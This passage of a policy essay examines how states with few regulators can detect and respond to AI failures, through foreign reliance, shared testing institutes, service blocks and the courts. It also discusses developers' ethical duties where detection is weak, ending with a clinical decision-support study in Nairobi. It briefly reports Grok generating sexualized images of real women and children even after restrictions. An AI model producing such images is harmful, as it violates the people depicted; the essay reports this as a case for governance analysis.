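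The Kenyan case could change those incentives. The questions the High Court referred to the panel include whether a platform's AI systems can breach the constitutional right to equality by treating regions differently. If the panel finds that they can, a developer that tests its safeguards thoroughly in English but hardly at all in Amharic might face a similar claim.

Outsiders will also find it harder to warn AI developers than it was to warn Facebook. Schissler and Madden could take examples to Facebook's headquarters because they could see the posts. Chatbot conversations are private, so a local group would see a wrong dose only if the parent who received it showed them the message. The developer may be the only organisation able to see that thousands of parents are getting the same answer, and it will notice only if it pays someone who knows the language to look.

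## What states with few regulators can do

A government that requires companies to report when their chatbots give wrong drug doses may never learn of these errors unless it has staff to receive the reports, test the chatbots and punish companies that don't report. Many states have adopted AI rules without hiring such staff.

### Rules without enforcement

The Global Index on Responsible AI, compiled by a South African think tank, compares AI policy in 135 countries. African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026) gives the main results of the second edition:

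| | Global North | Global South | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 55 | 27 | about 35 |
| Policies with evidence of implementation | not given | 45% | 55% |
| Policies that are not legally binding | 42% | 78% | not given |

The think tank hired one local expert in each country to collect evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025. A budget, a consultation or an oversight body could each count as evidence of implementation, so 45 percent probably overstates how often these policies constrain anyone. A single expert could also miss work that an agency never publicised, which would make the figure too low.

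The overall score is a poor guide to enforcement. Nigeria scores 45.9 and Singapore 45.2, although Singapore's government is much better equipped to carry out the policies it adopts. The African results are more informative because they separate kinds of policy. African governments had implemented about 66 percent of their policies on labour and skills, but only 20 percent of those on ethics and sustainability. One plausible reason is that a ministry can run a training course with its existing staff but would have to hire people to supervise companies.

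*Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) compares Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia with the European Union. Bangladesh's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies. Chowdhury and Das, both former civil servants there, expect one of these, a data authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from a ministry, most with no background in machine learning. Ghana's 2023 strategy promised a Responsible AI Office and Indonesia's 2020 strategy an ethics council, but neither exists. In 2023, the year it approved its policy, Rwanda had raised $1.2 million of the $76.5 million it needed over five years, less than 2 percent. That figure doesn't include anything raised since.

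Rich countries fall behind too. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states had designated their enforcement bodies, although the deadline was August 2025. Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, several of them wealthy. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions are legally binding, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find.

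### Isomorphic mimicry

Weak states often copy the institutions of stronger ones. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, use the term *isomorphic mimicry* for adopting the outward form of a successful organisation in a way that hides a failure to do its job. One of their examples is rural schooling in India in the 1990s. The government had built schools and hired teachers, but researchers who surveyed several states found 48 percent of the teachers absent.

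Mimicry persists because governments and donors reward it. A minister can announce a new AI office within a year, while a working inspectorate may take decades to build. If the announcement brings in as much money and praise as the inspectorate would, officials have little reason to build the inspectorate. Pritchett and colleagues call this a capability trap. Donors can make it worse by giving a new organisation work too complex for it, which the paper calls premature load bearing. Seven AI regulators staffed by borrowed officials would be at obvious risk of this.

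An unenforced AI law may be a first step rather than mimicry, since a law usually has to exist before anyone can hire its inspectors. A better test is the agency's record after a few years, such as how many complaints it has resolved and how many systems it has examined. Copying can also be sensible, and Pritchett and colleagues accept it for problems with a universal technical solution, such as vaccines. A state could probably copy, word for word, a rule that companies must keep chatbot conversations for a year, but it would have to build its own inspectorate.

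The paper estimates that countries like Haiti and Liberia would take many decades to reach India's administrative capability and millennia to reach Singapore's. Nobody can forecast government that far ahead, but even a few decades is too long to wait when people already ask chatbots about medicines. In the meantime, a state can rely on another country's regulatory work, share specialists with its neighbours, or use its existing powers.

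### Relying on a foreign regulator

In *regulatory reliance*, a regulator uses another regulator's assessment in place of its own. It still makes the final decision, but gives the foreign assessment "significant weight", in the words of a World Health Organization presentation by Sillo (2024). WHO's *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020) traces the practice to a 1969 scheme for certifying the quality of medicines in international trade.

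Reliance can be quick. WHO runs a procedure that helps countries register diagnostic tests using existing assessments. Forty-one national authorities have joined and have registered 38 products in an average of 71 days. Medical device regulators in richer countries use reliance too, because complex technology is stretching everyone's resources, according to their international forum (IMDRF, 2026).

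Accepting a foreign approval saves time, which regulators are supposed to spend on work that no foreign authority can do. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) gives vigilance and market surveillance, both parts of post-market surveillance, as examples. Reliance can therefore replace tests before release but not any step of the detection chain, so a ministry that accepts a foreign approval still needs its own staff.

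A foreign approval also has the same limit as any test done elsewhere. An approval based on English dosing questions is good evidence that the chatbot knows how much paracetamol a child of a given weight needs, but not that it can understand the local word for "spoon".

Medicines regulators sometimes deal with this by asking for a *bridging study*, a smaller local trial that checks whether foreign results also apply there. A health ministry could do the same for the chatbot by accepting the English results and asking 300 dosing questions in the local language. If none of the answers were dangerous, the rule of three would put the rate of dangerous answers at no more than about 1 percent, provided the questions resembled the ones parents ask. One nurse could check all the answers in 25 hours, at five minutes each. The ministry would have to repeat the test when the developer changed the model.

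A harder problem is that there may be no foreign approval to rely on. The EU does not approve general-purpose models before release. It requires developers to document them, but Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a developer can easily give European customers full documentation and everyone else much less, because the model is the same and only the paperwork differs. They also cite the opposing view that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, which users everywhere then receive. Both views could be right. A Kenyan patient might benefit from a safeguard that Europe required, while the Kenyan health ministry has no document listing the languages the developer tested. A ministry that buys a system can demand this document in the contract, but it can't do so for a chatbot that patients download themselves.

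### Sharing specialists

Few small states could afford a team that tests AI models, but a group of them could. If each of Africa's 54 countries paid for two specialists, a shared institute would have 108. The EU's AI Office has about 140, according to Chowdhury and Das. Sharing also avoids duplicate work, because many languages cross borders. Nigeria and Niger can both use a test in Hausa, and most of East Africa can use one in Swahili.

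Medicines regulators in Africa have tried pooling their work on two scales. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started a scheme called ZAZIBONA to assess applications for new medicines together. The African Medicines Agency is meant to coordinate such work across the continent. The African Union adopted the agency's treaty in February 2019, and it came into force in November 2021 after fifteen countries had ratified it. The agency got its first director-general only in 2025.

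Researchers have proposed an African AI safety institute that would test models in the continent's languages and advise its governments. If it needed a treaty, it could take as long to set up as the medicines agency did, and models released when negotiations began would be obsolete by the time it opened. A few willing countries could start sooner and let others join later, as the founders of ZAZIBONA did. They would need to agree on which languages and uses to test first, and the languages of a country that paid little might be tested last.

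Schwab and colleagues found that existing evaluation bodies can observe a model but not order anyone to change it, and a shared institute would also face this problem. Governments are unlikely to let an international body ban products in their territory, so each would have to act on the findings itself. They could agree in advance to respond publicly within, say, 30 days of a serious finding. That would not guarantee a correction, but it would prevent a report from going unread because no one in the ministry was assigned to read it.

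### Blocking a service

Blocking a service takes much less expertise than evaluating it. In January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Many of these images appeared publicly on X, Musk's social network. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok over this (Trajano 2026, *Grok*), and two neighbours soon followed.

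| Country | Block | Access restored |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | About 1 February, on conditions |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January |
| Philippines | Announced 15 January | By 26 January |

Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's regulator sent the companies formal notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, TechNode Global (2026) reported. Company representatives met officials on 21 January, after the block, and the regulator lifted it two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok* (2026). Indonesia obtained a written commitment to "concrete steps", and xAI told the Philippines that it would exclude pornographic content entirely, SpaceDaily reported.

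All three governments had blocked websites before, over pornography, gambling or illegal goods. Trajano argues that this experience, rather than religious conservatism, explains why they moved faster than many richer countries. They needed no AI law or AI specialists to act.

It is less clear how much the blocks achieved. On 3 February, after all three countries had begun restoring access, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that Grok still made sexualized images of people when nine reporters tested it, even when they told it that the subjects did not consent. But the companies had apparently fixed the part of the problem that outsiders could easily see, since Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in the same large numbers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

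Even that improvement may have had other causes. Around the time of the first blocks, the company had limited image generation to paying users in response to a worldwide backlash, which Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) describes. Britain and the EU also opened investigations. The promises to the three governments are better evidence of the blocks' effect, because the companies made them directly to get access restored.

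A state has to know about a harm before it can block the service responsible, and Grok's images were unusually easy to find. If a chatbot gave wrong doses in private conversations, the state would not know to block it until somebody had completed the earlier steps of the detection chain. A block would also take away the chatbot's correct answers. If 9,990 of every 10,000 dosing answers were right and parents had no nurse to ask instead, a block could do more harm than the wrong answers. Ordering the company to switch off only the dosing answers would be better, but the state would need the company's cooperation.

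Blocking also works best for countries with large markets. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines together have more than 400 million people. A country of two million would have less influence, especially over a developer that loses money on free users and might save money by leaving. Partly for this reason, Trajano wants Southeast Asian governments to set common standards, and warns that separate bans may lead users to get around the block or switch to less regulated services.

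The most serious objection is that a government can use the same power against its critics. Indonesia blocked Grok under a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. In 2022, officials used that regulation to temporarily block PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam because the companies hadn't registered with the government. A ministry with this power could block a chatbot for describing a corruption scandal and justify the block as a safety measure.

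Blocks are harder to impose in Britain, where the regulator, Ofcom, has to ask a court to order one. The court may do so only if the block is proportionate and would prevent significant harm, as Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* explains. Going to court takes time, which matters when images of children are spreading. A state could allow an emergency block that expires after two weeks unless a judge extends it, and require the ministry to publish its reasons. Malaysia's block would have fitted within the two weeks. In a country without independent judges, though, such a law would give the government a tool for censorship and only a modest gain in safety.

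### Courts and data-protection law in Kenya

Kenya's case against Worldcoin shows what a state can do with general laws and independent courts. Worldcoin is a digital identity and cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises. Kenyans who signed up received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50). More than 350,000 registered within a week of the project's launch, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*.

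In June 2022, Kenya's data-protection commissioner directed the companies behind Worldcoin to restrict their data processing for 60 days or until they had shown a lawful basis for it. The companies replied that they would continue. The government suspended Worldcoin only in 2023, after the mass registrations, and the commissioner cancelled the companies' registration certificates that September. By then, iris data from hundreds of thousands of people was already on servers abroad.

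The Katiba Institute, also a petitioner in the case against Meta, had gone to court with four other groups that August. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), a judge of the High Court of Kenya ruled that the companies had collected the data unlawfully, because they had not properly assessed the risks and because consent obtained with cryptocurrency was not freely given. The judge barred them from collecting more data on those terms and gave them seven days to delete what they had.

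Two of the judge's procedural rulings could help in AI cases. The companies argued that the groups should have complained to the commissioner first. But only people whose data is at stake can complain under the data-protection act, so the judge held that the groups could go straight to court. Kenya's constitution also lets anyone sue in the public interest, so a case can begin without a victim who has noticed the harm, traced it to a company and found a lawyer.

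The companies also objected that the groups had not served court papers on them abroad. The judge rejected this because the companies had agents and lawyers in Kenya and had already taken part in the case without protest. This ruling and the Meta case suggest that a developer with no agents or contractors in Kenya would be harder to sue there.

The process was slow even with these advantages. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the commissioner confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the seven-day deadline and three and a half years after the first directive. The companies may have deleted the data earlier, since the commissioner's confirmation followed an audit. The court did not order compensation for the people whose irises Worldcoin had scanned.

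Existing law also covers only some AI failures. A data-protection commissioner can act when a company collects medical conversations unlawfully, but wrong advice about a dose falls under consumer, medical or negligence law. Where no law fits, a parliament can give an established regulator new powers, as Kenya's did with digital lenders. That regulator already has the office, lawyers and complaints desk that a new AI agency would have to create. Such arrangements are common, as four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. But an agency with a backlog may put the unfamiliar work last.

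### What exporting countries could do

A developer's home government has far more power over it than a distant health ministry does. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on hazardous chemicals in force since 2004, offers one model for using that power on behalf of importing countries. Under its rule of *prior informed consent*, when members add a chemical to the treaty's list, each country receives a document on the hazards and decides whether to accept imports, accept them with conditions or refuse them. The exporting country must then make its companies respect that decision.

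This arrangement helps a country with few inspectors by giving it an assessment it did not have to produce and by leaving much of the enforcement to customs officers and regulators in the exporting country. To limit protectionism, the arrangement requires a country that refuses a chemical to refuse it from every other source as well and to stop producing it for domestic use.

The convention also has a special procedure that lets a developing country propose listing a pesticide that is harming people under local conditions, even if farmers elsewhere use it safely with protective clothing. An AI version might let Ethiopia give notice that a translation model was unsafe for discharge instructions in Tigrinya. The developer's home government would then have to pass the warning to other countries and make sure the developer complied with any restriction Ethiopia imposed.

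Several things would make this harder for AI than for chemicals. Chatbots reach users over the internet and anyone can copy a downloadable model, so neither has to pass through a port as a drum of pesticide does. Developers may also change their systems every few months, while the convention's members meet only every two years. Listing normally requires consensus, and since 2006 a few countries have blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, signed the convention in 1998 but has never ratified it.

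A narrower version could avoid some of these problems by covering only products sold to governments, clinics and lenders, where the sale has a contract and a known buyer. The exporting country could require the developer to give the buyer's regulator its test results, list the languages it had not tested, and wait for an answer before the system went into use. But a ministry with nobody to read the documents might approve everything, or leave a useful system waiting for months. The convention has the same problem, because consent is informed only if somebody in the importing country can understand the information.

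Jurisdictions that export AI could also act without a treaty. The EU or California could extend its incident-reporting rules to require notice to the country where the harm occurred. If a developer learned that its chatbot's advice had poisoned a child in Kenya, it would have to tell Kenya's health ministry as well as its own regulator. The ministry would need one official to receive the notice and warn clinics, which is a much smaller job than evaluating the model.

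## Do developers owe more where others cannot detect failure?

No law clearly requires a developer to tell Kenya's health ministry that its chatbot has poisoned a child. The developer might still owe the ministry that warning as a matter of ethics, and owe Kenyan families more care than it takes elsewhere. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A company must take reasonable care to find and correct the harm its product does.
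2. How much care is reasonable depends on how much of that harm other people will catch.
3. Where detection is weak, other people catch little.

If all three are true, the company must take more care where institutions are weak at detecting failures. Philosophers worked out most of this reasoning decades ago, for factories, pesticides and drug trials.

### Why a company owes care to people abroad

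In "Exporting Hazards" (1981), the philosopher Henry Shue considered companies that move dangerous manufacturing to countries with weaker safety rules. He argued that the duty not to harm people applies across borders, and that a company must not cut its costs by leaving workers exposed to injury, even if it brings jobs and the country gains on the whole.

Shue's argument applies to a developer's decision not to look for wrong doses from its chatbot, because the developer saves money while families bear the risk. The wrong doses themselves are less deliberate than an unguarded machine, since nobody chose them to save money.

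In *Moral Minimums for Multinationals* (1989), Donaldson proposed minimum standards for companies abroad, on matters such as fairness, free speech and subsistence. He drew on another of Shue's ideas, that each right creates duties to avoid depriving people of it, to help protect them from losing it, and to aid those who have already lost it. These duties apply to companies only in part, as Enderle explains in *‘Business and Human Rights’ from Donaldson to Ruggie* (2015).

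Correcting a chatbot's wrong doses falls under the duty to avoid harm, which companies have least reason to dispute. Paying for a poison centre to treat children harmed by other products would be aid, and a company could more easily say this was somebody else's job. Enderle isn't persuaded by Donaldson's philosophical justification for his list of rights, but a duty not to poison children doesn't depend on the list's details.

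Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), every company should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm it is involved in, wherever it operates. This responsibility is separate from legal liability. Enderle points out that the principles came from extensive consultation with governments and companies, and leave their philosophical justification to others. They are therefore better evidence of what companies have agreed to than of what is right.

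### Does it matter what others would catch?

The second premise is familiar from the sale of medicines. In American law, a company that sells a prescription drug can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. If it sells the drug over the counter, it has to warn the patient directly, because no doctor has to prescribe it.

The value of a precaution also depends on what would happen without it, so one that is barely worth its cost in one country can be clearly worth it in another. Suppose a fault in the dosing chatbot harms 10 children a week, and the developer could pay for checks that would find and fix it within a week. If clinics and regulators would otherwise have got the fault fixed in two weeks, the checks spare 10 children. If they would have taken two years, the checks spare about 1,030.

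Goodin's *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985) gives a moral reason for the same conclusion. Goodin traces special responsibilities to the other person's vulnerability, whereas people usually trace them to a promise or a contract. His book of the same year, *Protecting the Vulnerable*, develops this into a general theory. According to a summary in the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle*, we are responsible for protecting other people's interests to the extent that they depend on our choices. A child with no nurse nearby to recognise an overdose depends more on the developer than a child with a nurse who would recognise it.

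Taken alone, this principle is very demanding, because millions of poor people would benefit from an AI company's money and so, in a sense, depend on its choices. The argument about detection relies only on a narrower version that covers dangers the company's own product creates.

A duty that grows when others do less might encourage them to do less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) discusses this problem, known as *moral hazard*, in theories that limit how far anyone may profit from a person in need. Someone who can count on such limits may take more risks. Similarly, a ministry that expects developers to find every fault may put off hiring inspectors. The entry suggests not applying the limits to vulnerabilities that people are responsible for. That exception wouldn't excuse the developer here, because the children and their parents did not set the ministry's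 budget.

Companies have usually promised equal care everywhere. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* (Castleman, 2016) recounts that after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, leading corporations announced that they applied uniform standards of worker and environmental protection worldwide. A uniform standard rules out taking less care in poor countries, but the same effort protects people less where no inspector or hospital adds to it. The Guiding Principles avoid this problem by giving companies the same responsibility everywhere while letting how they meet it vary with the risks and the context.

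The third premise, that other people catch little, has to be checked for each kind of failure. Indonesia noticed and blocked Grok's sexualized images within days, but no country is known to have a routine way of catching wrong doses given by a chatbot. A developer would have to find out whether clinics ask about chatbots and whether anyone accepts reports in the local language. Counting complaints isn't enough, for the reasons given earlier.

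Even if all the premises are true, the developer owes more only where it can do something useful. It can hire people to test its model's answers in Hausa, but it can't supply a district with nurses. The duty also ends where further precautions would cost far more than the harm they would prevent.

### Three standards from the HIV trials

A dispute about drug trials in the 1990s helps show how much more a developer might owe. In 1994, researchers in the United States and France found that the drug zidovudine cut HIV transmission from mothers to babies by about two-thirds. The treatment ran from pregnancy until six weeks after birth and cost about $800 per mother, which few African health systems could afford. Researchers then tested shorter, cheaper courses in poor countries. In most of these trials, some women received a placebo.

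In 1997, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the campaign group Public Citizen condemned the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, arguing that researchers were letting babies catch HIV when they knew how to prevent it. The heads of two US health agencies replied that women in these countries would otherwise have received no treatment, and that a placebo would show most quickly and clearly whether a short course worked. In Thailand, about 19 percent of babies in the placebo group caught HIV, compared with 9 percent of those whose mothers took the short course. The result gave poor countries an affordable treatment, but about one in ten babies in the placebo group caught an infection that even the short course would have prevented.

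The two sides were applying different standards, and a third lies between them:

| Standard | What the comparison group would receive | What the chatbot's developer would owe |
|---|---|---|
| The best anywhere | The full $800 course | As much protection as parents have in a rich country |
| The best locally attainable | The best treatment the country could provide with reasonable outside help | Whatever precautions are feasible there at reasonable cost |
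| No worse than before | A placebo | No more harm than families would suffer without the chatbot |

Requiring a developer to match the best protection available anywhere is too demanding, because much of the protection in rich countries comes from hospitals, courts and regulators that no AI company can build. A developer held to this standard would have to withdraw from most countries.

The standard of being no worse than before is too weak. Suppose 300 children a year would suffer overdoses without the chatbot, 250 would with an unmonitored one, and 60 would if speakers of the language checked its answers every month. The unmonitored chatbot meets the standard, but 190 children a year suffer overdoses that a cheap precaution would have prevented.

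The defence of the placebo trials also gives little support to a developer that skips monitoring. The researchers withheld treatment to learn something that could help later patients, and they followed the women and tested their babies. The developer learns nothing by skipping monitoring, and nobody follows its users.

The standard that fits a duty of reasonable care is the best locally attainable one, because it takes account of cost. But "attainable" is open to abuse. Women in poor countries went without zidovudine partly because of the manufacturer's price, so treating its absence as a fact about the country let other people's choices set the standard. *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research*, by the philosopher Alex John London, criticises a narrow test of whether two clinical settings are similar and argues that a broader one better prevents researchers from exploiting "the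 brute fact of social deprivation".

Similarly, an AI developer that says nobody can review complaints in Amharic may mean only that it has hired nobody who reads Amharic, much as Facebook once had almost no Burmese speakers. The claim should be judged by what the developer could arrange at reasonable cost.

### If a company may stay away, why can't it take less care?

No one obliges a company to offer a chatbot in Tigrinya. If it offers one with poor safeguards and parents are still better off than before, it seems odd to say the company has behaved worse than one that ignored them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called this the *nonworseness claim* but rejected it, as Faraci (2019) notes in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*. Philosophers have mostly debated the claim in connection with sweatshops, where workers may earn more than they could elsewhere.

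Berkey (2016), in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, sets out the reasoning:

- The company may choose not to deal with these people at all.
- A voluntary deal that benefits both sides can't be morally worse than no deal.
- An option that is no worse than a permissible one is itself permissible.
- The company may therefore deal with them on any terms that both sides accept and benefit from.

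The nonworseness claim applies only if users benefit, which is hard to establish where detection is weak. Suppose a chatbot with a million users spares 300 children a year from serious harm. Its errors might injure 100 others, leaving families better off overall, or 600, leaving them worse off. With weak detection, a year without reports of injury is consistent with either number. A developer therefore can't use the nonworseness claim to excuse a lack of monitoring, because it would need monitoring to know that the claim applied.

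Some versions of the claim also exclude deals that harm third parties, and the child who takes the medicine never agreed to the deal. A defender could answer that each child gains on average, before anyone knows whom the errors will hurt, but supporting this answer would require the same missing evidence.

Even if good monitoring has shown that users gain, philosophers have found several ways to resist the argument. Muñoz's *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* borrows a case from Joe Horton in which a building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one child or both, but either rescue will crush your arms. Most people think you may save neither, but that if you attempt a rescue, you must save both. Avoiding the injury justifies saving neither child, but it can't justify saving one instead of two, because both rescues injure you equally.

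Supplying an AI model safely usually costs more than supplying it carelessly, so the comparison isn't exact, but the reasoning suggests that the size of the extra cost matters. If a developer spends $1 million to serve a new language, and another $10,000 on checks would prevent most of the wrong doses, cost is a poor excuse for skipping the checks. If the checks would cost another $1 million, the excuse is much better, though the developer could still switch off dosing answers.

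In his reply, Faraci imagines an employer who pays a desperate worker far less than the business could afford. The worker is better off with the job, but the employer wrongs him by keeping an unfair share of what they produce together. The employer owes him this fairness only because they deal with each other, and wouldn't have wronged him in this way by never hiring him. The case seems similar to that of a developer that charges for its chatbot and keeps the money it saves by neglecting safety.

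Faraci also separates what the employer owes from what outsiders should do. If the only way to stop the unfair deal is to destroy the job, outsiders may do better not to intervene, even though the employer is acting wrongly. Similarly, a health ministry could decide not to block a carelessly deployed chatbot that helps more people than it harms, but that decision wouldn't show that the developer had done enough.

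Berkey instead questions the assumption that a company may stay away. He imagines ten people who need a life-saving drug and a man who has only one dose. The man sells the dose to one of them for 90 percent of her future income, and the other nine die. It would be strange if only the buyer had been wronged, since each of the nine would gladly have taken her place. His *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (2019) argues more generally that multinational companies have positive duties to the global poor. If he is right, people whose language a developer ignores may have as strong a complaint as people it serves badly.

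The replies disagree about whether a company may stay away, and Muñoz admits that it is still puzzling why a deal that benefits everyone can be wrong. But they all reject the inference from "we could have offered nothing" to "we may offer this on any terms". A defender of the nonworseness claim would have to hold that fairness doesn't matter in itself, which few people believe about wages or the price of rescue.

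### Should the state set the standard?

A foreign company has no democratic mandate to decide what risks Kenyans should take. Kenya's government might reasonably accept a chatbot that gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, because many parents have no nurse to ask. A Californian company that then withdrew the chatbot would be imposing its own preferences.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility goes beyond obeying local law and exists whether or not the government is able or willing to protect people. *Thomas Donaldson, Rights in the Global Market (1990)*, a set of university course notes, says companies need this responsibility because many governments lack the regulatory apparatus to hold them to even a minimum moral standard. If there is no law on chatbots because nobody had time to write one, that doesn't mean Kenyans have accepted the risk.

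Goodin (1988), in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, argues that a state's duty to its own citizens is a way of dividing up duties that everyone has to everyone. This works well when states do their part. When one can't, as with refugees, the general duty remains and others have to take it up. By this reasoning, a developer owes more where the ministry has no inspectors.

Still, the objection is right about who should make the final decision. The developer can measure how often a chatbot gives a wrong dose, but people who live a day's walk from the nearest nurse should judge whether that rate is acceptable. So the developer should find the facts, give them to the ministry, and follow any reasonable decision the ministry makes.

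Giving a government the facts is not always enough. By 1984, half a dozen US laws required companies to notify importing governments or get their express consent before exporting certain products banned or severely restricted at home. Multinational Monitor (1984) judged such measures only a partial answer for developing countries. If nobody at the responsible ministry can interpret an AI system's test results, the developer has to make a provisional decision about deployment.

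Donaldson's *The Ethics of International Business* (1989) offers a test for such decisions. When a host country's standard is lower because the country is poorer, the company asks whether people at home would accept the practice if they were equally poor. Americans with Kenyan incomes might well accept a less accurate chatbot, but they would be less likely to accept one whose maker could cheaply have checked its dosing answers but did not.

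### Is the deployer responsible instead?

A developer might say that the charity chose to use its model for medical advice, speaks the language and knows the patients. The Guiding Principles distinguish three ways in which a company can be involved in harm:

| The company's involvement | What it should do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop it and help make it good | The developer's own chatbot gives a wrong dose |
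| It contributes to the harm | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce the rest, and help make it good | The developer sells the model for medical use in a language it never tested |
| Its product is linked to harm that others cause | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm | A charity uses the model for dosing against the developer's clear instructions |

The examples are interpretations, since the principles predate chatbots. But a company's activities include its omissions, so a developer that ignores repeated warnings about a deployer could go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it.

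The developer also doesn't become less responsible just because the charity accepts responsibility. The charity is better placed to notice that its language has one word for all spoons, while only the developer can see that charities in four countries have reported the same fault. If the charity employs a pharmacist who reviews the answers every week, the developer can reasonably do less because somebody else is catching the errors, but it would have to check that the pharmacist exists. A contract that makes the charity responsible for safety doesn't make anyone safer if the charity cannot monitor the chatbot.

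Castleman similarly argues that global corporations in hazardous industries should take responsibility for their separate suppliers, contractors and distributors, and for companies that license their technology. An AI developer often has more control than a company that licenses out a factory design, because it can change or cut off a model that runs on its own servers. The Guiding Principles add that a company should consider whether cutting off a business partner would itself harm people.

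### Would a careless rival take over?

If a careful developer leaves a market, a careless one may take its customers. This is a good reason to stay but only a weak reason to be careless, since a developer that is as careless as its rival doesn't protect anyone from harm by staying.

The objection has more force if precautions raise the price and drive users away. Suppose a careless developer with 100,000 users would harm 10 in 10,000, or 100 people a year. Precautions would reduce this to 2 in 10,000, but users who leave would go to a rival that harms 20 in 10,000. If a tenth of them leave, 18 of the remaining users and 20 of those who left come to harm, for a total of 38. Precautions still prevent most of the harm in this case, and they would increase total harm only if more than 44 percent of users left.

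Checks that cost a few cents per user are unlikely to drive away that many people, but an expensive precaution might, especially if it makes the chatbot refuse questions that a rival answers. A developer that relies on this objection should therefore provide evidence about its own users, such as how many left after it introduced a similar safeguard elsewhere.

### Do users consent?

Adults should be free to take risks with products they find useful, and it would be patronising to assume that poor people can't judge what is good for them. A farmer who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes and still asks it about fertiliser has made his own choice.

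People can consent only to risks they know about. A mother who reads a general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't learn that nobody has tested the AI's dosing advice in her language. She is also deciding for a child, who can't consent. A trader whose lender uses AI may never learn that software assessed her. People who don't suspect a danger won't refuse it or report it, so consent is weakest in the same cases where detection is.

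Benjamin Powell and Matt Zwolinski, who defend sweatshops, argue that a worker can waive what an employer would otherwise owe her if that is the only way to get the job. Faraci replies that if you owe someone $100 and offer $50, and she accepts because she has no way to make you pay the rest, you still owe her the other $50. Likewise, a parent who clicks "accept" because there is no other source of advice hasn't released the developer from its duty to take reasonable care.

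An informed user can still accept some of the risk that remains after reasonable care. A clear warning in a language the user understands reduces what the developer must do for an ordinary adult asking about a recipe. It reduces that duty much less when the question is about a child's medicine, and it doesn't excuse a developer that later learns of a fault and tells nobody.

### Profit, free access and resale

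The case for greater care is strongest when a developer profits from the market, because the developer creates the danger, can often see the errors, and can pay for precautions with the money it earns from users. It should meet the best standard attainable locally and help remedy the harm it causes. Competition and a weak government may affect how it does this, but they don't excuse a lack of effort.

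Faraci's argument applies less strongly to a developer that gives free access, because the developer isn't keeping an unfair share of any payment, though it may still gain data or future customers. It still has a duty not to harm people, and under the Guiding Principles a company's good works don't offset its failures. Under Muñoz's argument, even a developer that helps for free must take precautions that cost little compared with what it is already spending. A generous developer with a small budget may narrow its service, for example by refusing dosing questions in languages nobody has checked, but it may not use free access as a reason to leave a known dangerous fault in place.

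A developer owes the least, at first, when someone resells its product without its knowledge. If a small company buys access to a model in one country and sells a dosing app built on it in another, the model's developer can't test an app it has never heard of. It should still take reasonable steps to notice such uses and give people who aren't its customers a way to report harm. Once it learns of the app, it should use whatever influence it has, for example by demanding changes or, after considering who depends on the app, ending the reseller's access. The Guiding Principles don't require it to compensate victims of harm to which it is merely linked, but that changes if it ignored signs of harm. If the reseller is using a downloaded copy of the model, the developer can't correct or withdraw it, so most of its duty falls before release, when it can still test the model and publish which languages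 and uses it hasn't checked.

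## Should deployment wait for oversight?

A company or health ministry that can't yet detect an AI tool's failures could hold the tool back until it can. Waiting prevents harm that nobody would have noticed, but patients miss out on the tool's benefits in the meantime. Some of the best evidence on how large those benefits might be comes from a chain of private clinics in Nairobi.

### Two studies at Penda Health

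Most patients at Penda Health's 16 clinics see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship but no medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. It then shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, or red for a serious problem the officer must acknowledge. The officer makes every decision.

In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to the two groups. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes of 5,666 visits. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The figures imply that about 49 percent of visits in that group had treatment errors,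 compared with 57 percent in the other group. At that rate, the tool would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits a year at Penda.

The AI's effect on patients' recovery is less clear. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 60 percent of patients didn't respond. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

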